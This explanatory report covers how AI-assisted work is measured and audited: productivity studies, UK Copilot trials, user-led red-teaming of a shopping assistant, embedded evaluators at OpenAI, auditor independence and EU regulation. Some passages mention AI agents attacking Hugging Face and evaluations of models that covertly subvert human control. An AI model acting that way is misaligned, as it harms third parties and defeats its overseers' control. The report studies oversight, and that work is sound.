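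The remaining increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. It may have come from AI, such as better models, or from something else, so He and colleagues put AI's effect on the company's output between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two alternative methods, which compare AI users only with programmers who had not yet adopted it, gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Programmers also chose how heavily to use AI, and the most productive may simply have used it most.

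A target gives people a reason to inflate their count of pull requests, perhaps by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, but the data don't show whether programmers were repairing old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

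Other figures from the same company are less flattering:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active programmer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Spending on Claude Code per programmer per month | $42 | $856 |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the review figures cover the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Slower problems, such as code that no employee understands, would not appear in that figure.

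A manager who looks only at merged pull requests would call the project a success. A manager responsible for security might be more concerned that human review had become rarer and more often a formality. Both are judging the same programmers from the same records, but the first is measuring output and the second is looking at how the programmers work with the AI.

The gain can also shrink as the measure moves closer to what customers receive. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone usually has to review new code, test it and decide to release it before customers can use it, and writing code faster does not necessarily speed up those stages. A software company can track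 its own work through every stage, and on to sales and complaints.

### The UK government's Copilot trials

British government departments tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and evaluated it in several ways. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 staff in 12 organisations during the last three months of 2024. In a survey near the end, users estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day, choosing from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The service took the midpoint of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, which it converted to 13 days a year. Of the users surveyed, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

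The survey drew 7,115 responses, all from people with access to Copilot, so there was no comparison group. The answers were people's own estimates, which are often wrong. People who were not using Copilot seem to have been less likely to respond. Only 2% of respondents said they had not used it at all, but about one licence holder in five had not used it in the previous 30 days, according to usage data.

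The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial and also evaluated its own 1,000 licences, of which about 70% went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), describes a more demanding way to count time. The in-house evaluation team asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The team counted the difference as time saved. If licence holders discarded Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the team counted all the time spent on it as a loss.

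Suppose someone uses Copilot to draft a briefing in 25 minutes instead of 45, then spends 12 minutes making an image they wouldn't otherwise have made and 8 minutes on a summary they throw away. They might say Copilot saved them 20 minutes that day. By the department's method, they saved 20 − 12 − 8 = 0 minutes.

Even with these deductions, the team found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest in written work. Scheduling and generating images took longer with Copilot. Staff made slides more than seven minutes faster on average but had to correct them because the quality was worse, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Colleagues without Copilot told the team they had seen no improvement in the productivity of those who had it. The department found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity.

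Copilot may still have had an effect. The colleagues' opinion came from a focus group of six, and people could easily miss that a coworker had saved 26 minutes. The Department for Business and Trade also says its study lacked a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without Copilot. The department looked for changes in productivity in more places than the cross-government survey did, but neither study measured how much work staff completed.

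A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), covers 3,549 staff and combines a survey of Copilot users, which drew 1,716 responses, with a survey of a comparison group. Users saved an average of 19 minutes a day, and 73% reported better work, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026). The department did not assign licences at random or measure anything before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. Users may therefore have differed from the comparison group from the start.

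A department that wants a better answer could give Copilot to randomly chosen teams and count something it already records, such as cases closed or letters answered, before and after. It should still ask staff about Copilot, because some benefits would probably not show up in a count of closed cases. At the Department for Business and Trade, for example, neurodiverse employees were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues.

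### Who wants the tool to have worked

Managers who buy an AI tool, or order staff to use it, have a stake in its success. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the executive who set the target also chose the measure. After the Government Digital Service ran its trial, Microsoft advertised a joint webinar about the results, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, with a session headed "Independent Evaluation". The service is independent of Microsoft, but it ran the trial as part of a government initiative to drive AI adoption.

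This interest doesn't always decide the result. The Department for Business and Trade published an unflattering finding from its own staff, and the software company let outside researchers analyse its records. But the company remains anonymous and its data are private, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis. A company whose AI project had failed would have less reason to open its records, so published case studies may over-represent successes.

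Workers' own interests can bias their assessments in either direction. Shopify, an online commerce company, made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee, according to He and colleagues, who also note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. In such a workplace, employees who call the tool useless may look unwilling to change, while those who say it does half the job may wonder whether their employer will want half as many people. A favourable survey could therefore reflect real benefits or fear of criticising the tool, and an unfavourable one could reflect real problems or fear of redundancy.

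The same concern applies in principle to Epoch, whose researchers judged software that might one day replace them. Strict grading would protect their jobs, though Epoch did hand over part of its chart-making once a model was good enough. An employer can reduce these pressures by letting staff answer anonymously, keeping the results out of performance reviews, and assigning the evaluation to people who had no part in choosing the tool. Measuring output avoids asking staff at all, but employees who know the measure can work towards it.

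### Audits by users

Users can also look for failures deliberately. In a user-led audit, ordinary people try many different requests on an AI system and report what goes wrong. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In 2021, Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping software. At DEF CON, a hacking conference, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tried to make leading chatbots misbehave. Park and colleagues also cite earlier research that found everyday users notice failures experts overlook, especially those that arise only in particular circumstances or when people use a product in unexpected ways. In a field study lasting several weeks, users of the auditing tool WeAudit found subtle faults in image generators, and the professionals who received their reports found the reports useful.

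In user-led audits, people run out of ideas, and many leave out valid findings because writing reports is tedious. Park and colleagues tested whether AI could help. They asked 71 students, most with no experience of such testing, to find failures in an AI shopping assistant during two 12-minute rounds, one with AI help and one without. In the assisted round, one AI tool suggested messages to send, such as a question about which supplements could replace a medicine the shopper's mother could not afford. A second tool flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

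With AI help, 51 of 310 messages drew out the kind of failure the student was looking for, compared with 11 of 248 without it. Individual students also tried more kinds of attack, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But the group had covered every kind of attack even without help, so the AI did not broaden the group's search, and variety is the main reason to involve many users. Six participants said the suggestions had shaped or narrowed their own ideas. If AI gives every tester similar ideas, an audit could find more successful attacks but miss the unusual ones that experts would never have thought of.

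The students also relied heavily on the AI to judge what they had found. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, and in 96% of those the students recorded the same type of failure. They rated 43% of assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. A message can miss its target and still expose another fault, but some participants thought the AI flagged harmless answers. Of the 160 reports that the AI drafted, students submitted 150 unchanged.

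The students therefore barely reviewed these reports, a problem that an audit of human-AI work should detect. The AI helpers and the shopping assistant also ran on versions of the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots. The students were working in a class with 12 minutes per round, and people with a personal stake in the answers might have checked them more carefully. But an organisation that collects AI-assisted reports should at least record which parts the user wrote. The four industry professionals whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted further information, including what the testers had covered and whether an attack still worked after a fix.

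### People who are affected but are not users

Patients and job applicants often have no part in choosing or using the AI that affects them. A doctor can report that AI-drafted replies make the work less tiring, but the patient is the one who finds out whether a reply answered the question. A clinic's interests can also conflict with its patients' interests. The clinic may save money by having its doctors spend less time checking each draft, while its patients bear much of the risk of a missed mistake.

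An employer can track how well the people it hires perform, but it rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, so it can't notice some of its hiring mistakes. If a recruiter and a screening program together turn away many good candidates, the employer's records may still show capable new staff. Rejected applicants know their own qualifications, but they can't see who else applied or whether the software or the recruiter made the decision.

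Park and colleagues list a method that could help, which is to send an AI system two requests that differ only in a stated characteristic of the person and compare the answers. In hiring, this would mean submitting pairs of applications that match except in, for example, the applicant's age. A single applicant could learn little from one pair, since chance might explain any difference, but a trade union or an anti-discrimination group could submit hundreds. The results would show whether the whole process treats the two sets of applicants differently. To find out whether the software or the recruiter's use of it is at fault, the testers would need the employer's records, which the employer has little reason to hand over voluntarily.

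## The case for independent auditors

An independent auditor with access to an employer's hiring records could find out whether older applicants drop out because of the screening program or the recruiter. A trade union's matched applications can't show this. The auditor would also have no reason to prefer one explanation, because it neither sells the program nor manages the recruiter.

Raji and colleagues argue that a company's own auditors, and the contractors it hires, tend to neglect harm to people outside the company. These auditors examine what the company asks them to, which is usually its legal liability or whether staff followed its procedures. A clinic's internal review of AI-drafted replies could miss such harm if the reviewers measured how long doctors spend on each message but never asked patients whether they understood the answer.

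Independent auditors can also use the same method at different companies. A customer can't rank three assistants by their developers' numbers if one developer surveys its staff about the time its assistant saves, another counts accepted code changes, and a third has its model make an estimate. An auditor could give similar users the same tasks with each assistant and have the same people grade the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a standard audit process in which auditors choose specific methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

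Outsiders also have more reason to believe an auditor than a company with something to sell. Developers can't simply publish everything to earn that trust, because usage logs contain private conversations and some safety and security details are legitimately confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine such material in confidence and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) adds that third parties bring more varied expertise, which better reflects the many ways people use AI.

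Some people who make this case stand to gain from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI. These organisations have an interest in more companies commissioning audits, though they may not care whether a given assistant works. The value of an audit therefore depends on what the auditor would do.

### How an audit of a human-AI system would run

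Imagine a city benefits office where an AI assistant reads each application and drafts a decision, which a caseworker approves or changes. The developer claims that caseworkers process applications 20% faster with the assistant, without making more wrong decisions.

The auditor first has to restate this as a claim that evidence could show to be false. OpenAI's definition of a claim about model safety is a useful guide. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, such a claim should be specific enough to test and should state the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. For the benefits office, the claim would need to name the version of the assistant and the types of application. It should also specify whether the time includes correcting mistakes later, and how many extra errors would count as "more", perhaps two per 100 decisions. The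 auditor publishes the claim and the planned analysis before seeing any results, so nobody can change the threshold afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes letting auditors define their own measures instead of only validating the company's. Here, the auditor might add the number of successful appeals.

The auditor mainly compares caseworkers who use the assistant with caseworkers who use whatever they otherwise would, including the office's existing letter templates. To test for complementarity, the auditor also runs the assistant alone on the same files, without sending its decisions to applicants. If the assistant alone makes fewer errors than the caseworkers do with its help, their review is making the decisions worse.

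Next, the auditor draws applications at random from the office's queue, because a manager might choose easy ones. The auditor draws caseworkers from the whole staff, because volunteers are likely to be keener on the assistant than their colleagues. The number of applications needed in each group is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the usual error rate and d is the smallest difference that the audit needs to detect. The 16 gives the audit about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If caseworkers normally get 5% of decisions wrong and the auditor wants to detect a rise of two percentage points, each group needs about 1,900 applications. Detecting a rise of one point takes about 7,600.

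A 20% time saving usually takes far fewer applications to detect than a small rise in wrong decisions. An audit with 200 applications in each group might therefore confirm the time saving but measure the difference in wrong decisions only to within about four percentage points either way. A developer could then truthfully report that the audit "found no significant increase in errors", even though it had too few applications to detect a small one.

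A computer then randomly selects the applications for which the caseworker may use the assistant. Every caseworker handles some applications with it and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But a caseworker may carry habits learned from the assistant into unassisted work. Giving the assistant to some caseworkers and not others reduces this problem but requires a larger sample, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 50 applications per caseworker and a correlation of 0.02 between results from the same caseworker, the sample has to be nearly twice as large (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98).

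Whichever design it chooses, the auditor counts each application in the group the computer assigned it to, even if the caseworker ignored the assistant. Otherwise, caseworkers might use the assistant only for simple files, which would make it look faster than it is.

Experienced staff from another office then grade the decisions without knowing which ones involved AI. The auditor removes anything that would reveal this, such as the assistant's usual formatting, and asks the graders to guess which decisions involved AI. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the grading wasn't blind. Two people grade each decision, and a third settles disagreements.

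The grades measure how well the collaboration works, and the logs help to establish what kind of collaboration it is. If caseworkers approve most drafts within ten seconds of opening a 30-page file, they are reviewing them in name only, even if few errors have resulted so far. The auditor can test this by adding invented applications with drafts it knows are wrong and counting how many the caseworkers correct. Private interviews can reveal what the logs miss, such as caseworkers in the comparison group using a chatbot on their phones.

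Finally, the auditor publishes the results, along with a list of any changes to the plan and any information it requested but didn't get. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. A new version of the assistant, or a new rule about how carefully caseworkers must check its drafts, could make the benefits-office audit out of date within days.

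| Step | What the developer provides | What the deployer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim | A specific claim, and notice of any updates during the audit | A definition of a wrong decision |
| Choose the comparison | A way to run the assistant alone | Permission for staff to work without it |
| Sample tasks and users | A statement of which applications the assistant is meant for | Complete lists of applications and caseworkers |
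| Assign AI access | A switch that turns the assistant on or off for each application | Managers who won't override the assignment |
| Grade blind | Drafts without identifying marks | The files, and time for graders to read them |
| Inspect logs | Records of individual sessions, not just totals | Timestamps from its own system, and private interviews with staff |
| Publish | An agreement not to block unfavourable findings | The same agreement, and help with protecting applicants' privacy |

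Even excellent access to the developer may not be enough to run this audit, because the office controls the cases, the staff and the outcomes. Recent agreements on outside evaluation have mostly dealt with access to developers.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how far readers can rely on them. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

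In the benefits office, an auditor that relied heavily on the developer might recalculate the time saving from records the developer supplied. A more demanding auditor would select the records itself, compare them with the office's, and interview caseworkers. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to establish that nobody had deleted unfavorable sessions before it arrived. A headline that an independent auditor "verified" the 20% figure could describe any of these audits.

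The paper also warns against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor tests one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. To avoid these, it recommends examining a company's practices along with its models, using governance records and staff interviews as well as technical access. This suits human-AI work because a good assistant can still be part of a bad arrangement, such as one that gives caseworkers 30 seconds to check each decision.

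But the proposed audits would cover only part of the benefits office's claim. The paper recommends that auditors concentrate on misuse, unintended behaviour that causes harm, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Wrong decisions about people's benefits could count as harmful behaviour, but a false claim about speed would probably fall outside the audit.

Current practice also falls well short of the proposal. Most third-party assessments use public information and products, according to the paper. When developers share more, they usually negotiate individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For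 instance, a benefits office could answer complaints about wrong decisions by pointing to an audit that only checked the developer's arithmetic.

### Conditions for independence

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, published AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the standard, quotes several of its central provisions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Under these provisions, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist includes questions about particular kinds of conflict.

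The debate became more urgent after AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Outside evaluators had usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. To assess those risks, an auditor needs to see how people inside the company work with the model.

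In September, the heads of several leading developers called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside their companies. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

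More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers not to own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. They also wanted each developer to host several evaluators, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged staff, with exceptions for customers' data. Evaluators would have full editorial control, except for a time-limited redaction process for reasons such as privacy, security and intellectual property.

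OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions. It also wanted assessors to check whether its teams had followed the conditions of their safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. These checks would cover what people do as well as what the model does.

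Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Its principles concern models that covertly subvert their developers, but all three conditions apply to the benefits office too. An auditor with every log it wanted could still achieve little if the office had already signed a five-year contract for the assistant. Apollo also bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in its evaluation.

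GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI governance, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. The assessments would start with how developers monitor their own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. Monitoring and permissions partly concern human-AI work inside the company, because staff decide what to delegate to agents and how closely to watch them.

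### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether they do so in tests or in OpenAI's internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

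Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' written reasoning and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

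Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The assessment may well be useful, but a report written mainly for the assessed company's staff gives outsiders less to rely on than one written for the public.

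The agreements meet some of the letter's conditions better than others:

| Condition in the letter | What the agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations work on different questions |
| Publication with limited redactions | OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
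| Contact with the board | Transluce can take disputes to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings |
| Access equal to that of privileged staff | Transluce describes its access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access |

According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily,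 but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

The limits on talking to staff matter especially for assessing human-AI work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that colleagues routinely approve AI-written code without reading it. Session logs might show quick approvals, but not whether those colleagues had read the code elsewhere, so the engineer's account could be the best evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

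This right to describe the limits of an assessment is still valuable, because readers who know that OpenAI refused a request can give less weight to a reassuring conclusion. OpenAI is also not allowed to ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the finding, which could leave readers with a criticism they cannot check.

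Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. The distinction between access and evidence matters for human-AI work. Even with every session log from the benefits office, an auditor would lack comparable cases handled without the assistant. Conversely, Bean and colleagues did not see how developers had trained their language models, but they measured how well members of the public used them.

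None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to measure whether people do better work with its models. METR's assessment of Anthropic's AI-assisted research is closer to an audit of a human-AI system.

### Who funds and employs the evaluators

An auditor that is independent of the company it assesses can still have other conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members are too closely tied to the AI industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI safety.

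A useful test in METR's policy on conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published the full details of a conflict. METR applies this test to staff who work on an assessment, and Bak-Coleman asks the same question about the whole network of funders and former employees. Few people would regard a group as independent of the oil industry if BP's investors funded it through a charity and former BP staff ran it.

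These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. It is also unclear which way they would bias one. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, one who fears that AI will destroy humanity might prefer an alarming one, and some donors could have both motives. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would also remove many of the people who know how these systems work. Bak-Coleman is less concerned with individuals' motives than with whether the public has good reason to accept the evaluators as independent.

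People involved in the Forum responded to the post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then examined the standard and found several gaps.

One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, however, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and METR still answered no to this question. Another researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

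The wording of the checklist supports this criticism. But AEF-1 also contains the general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which should cover a job offer or a recent employer. METR did disclose the talks with Anthropic in its report's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The problem is that an evaluator has to recognise such a conflict without being asked about it. The checklist could easily add a question about the past four years and any current job discussions. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

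AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, but it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator can therefore have ties to both a company and its rival, and a rule about only one of them would leave the other tie unaddressed.

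**Funders.** Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator can't make its donors sell their shares, but it could ask them to declare their holdings and publish the answers. Besides disclosure, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Experiments in other industries have tested whether such changes affect auditors' findings.

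**Future access.** Bak-Coleman describes an evaluator who worries that an unflattering report will mean no job offer and no further invitations. This is the hardest problem to solve with a standard for evaluators, because the company decides whom to invite. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report. It also has a reason to be tough, since a reputation for leniency would make its later reports less valuable. Disclosing this conflict would inform readers but would not remove it.

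The letter's signatories recognised the danger when they asked for funding that would continue even if a developer disliked the findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, calling for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. It notes that safety claims currently rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Depending on its rules, the clearinghouse could also assign an auditor to the benefits office, so that neither the office nor the developer could choose a sympathetic one, but it would still need the power to secure access.

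### Whether companies act on the findings

An accurate audit may still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happened after outsiders reported problems with leading AI models. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could indicate a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

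The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers responded to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case.

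This does not mean companies ignored 86% of the risks. A developer might fix a fault without announcing it, describe the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault, or already have been working on it. But a customer who reads about a fault in an outside report usually can't tell whether the company has fixed it, and the next evaluator may have to start again.

The study is about AI models, and an employer might respond differently to an audit of its own staff and software. The benefits office would have to pay for wrong decisions and handle appeals, which would give it some incentive to improve. But if the auditor found that caseworkers were approving drafts without reading them, the obvious remedy would be to give them more time to read, which could eliminate the savings that justified buying the assistant.

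Casper and colleagues compare evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes could make companies' responses more consistent. An auditor could write similar terms into its contract with the benefits office. The office would have to answer each finding within 60 days, and six months later the auditor would return with a new set of wrong drafts to see whether caseworkers caught more. But an office that expected a bad result could refuse to sign.

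## The case for regulators

A regulator can assess the benefits office without its agreement. It can order the office to open its files, fine it for hiding them, and demand the same from every other office that uses the assistant, including those that expect a bad result. A private auditor can do none of this unless a law authorizes it.

The European Union's AI Act shows how far such powers can reach. It allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In March 2026 the Commission drafted detailed rules for these evaluations. As Uuk (2026) explains in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the draft would entitle the Commission to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the developer's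 own employees have. This is more access than Transluce obtained by negotiating with OpenAI. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

A regulator needs evidence from the workplace to tell whether caseworkers read the drafts they approve, because a model's weights would not show this. Under the AI Act, organisations that use "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, will have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months and cooperate with national authorities.

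The state can also punish false answers. A large company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information under the Act faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The penalty for incomplete information matters most here, because a developer that is asked for every study it ran commits an offence if it leaves out an unfavourable one.

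NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) argues that independent evaluation should be compulsory where the risks warrant it, as a check on false claims. One commenter it cites expected market incentives to favour lax audits, and another thought companies had few reasons to commission outside audits unless the law or their clients demanded them. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that internal assessment is currently the more mature practice but calls it "unlikely to be sufficient", partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

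Regulators also answer to the public through courts, legislatures and official auditors, and nobody can require the same of a private evaluator. For example, when New York City poorly enforced a law on hiring software, a state official investigated and published the numbers.

A government can design an assessment, collect the evidence or judge it without doing all three. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does each of these jobs in nine US auditing regimes, from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, compliance was costly to verify, risks were uncertain and failures could hurt outsiders. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and oversee private firms that do much of the rest.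 The study doesn't measure which way of dividing the work is most effective.

### What regulators lack

Public bodies have legal mandates and security clearances, but according to Stein and colleagues, their resources are inflexible and they build expertise only when the public cares enough about the risk. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. Studies of how people use AI are among the harder assessments to staff, because the methods aren't standardised and the work needs social scientists as well as engineers.

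Governments are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politicians facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to say hello. The AI Act became law in 2024, but developers will have replaced their models several times before its duties for high-risk systems apply. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

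Compulsory audits also cost money. The US Chamber of Commerce told NTIA to expect bills of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Other commenters replied that this is small compared with the cost of developing AI. A company with ten employees would find it harder to afford, which is why NTIA wanted shared standards and help with compliance.

The more serious worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen through its staff. Uuk notes that the Commission's draft rules on independence cover an outside expert's ties to developers over the previous 12 months, while the EU's medicines agency checks the previous three years and its food safety authority the previous five. The draft doesn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest or the Commission to publish the experts' findings. Yet Uuk, whose organisation campaigns for stricter control of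 AI, would let experts come straight from developers until August 2028, because too few other people can do the work.

### Laws that depend on who does what

Many laws apply only if software plays a large enough part in a decision, so an assessor has to establish how the person and the software work together before applying the law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice and aren't meant to rely primarily on it. The company that would have to follow the rule is usually the first to judge whether it applies.

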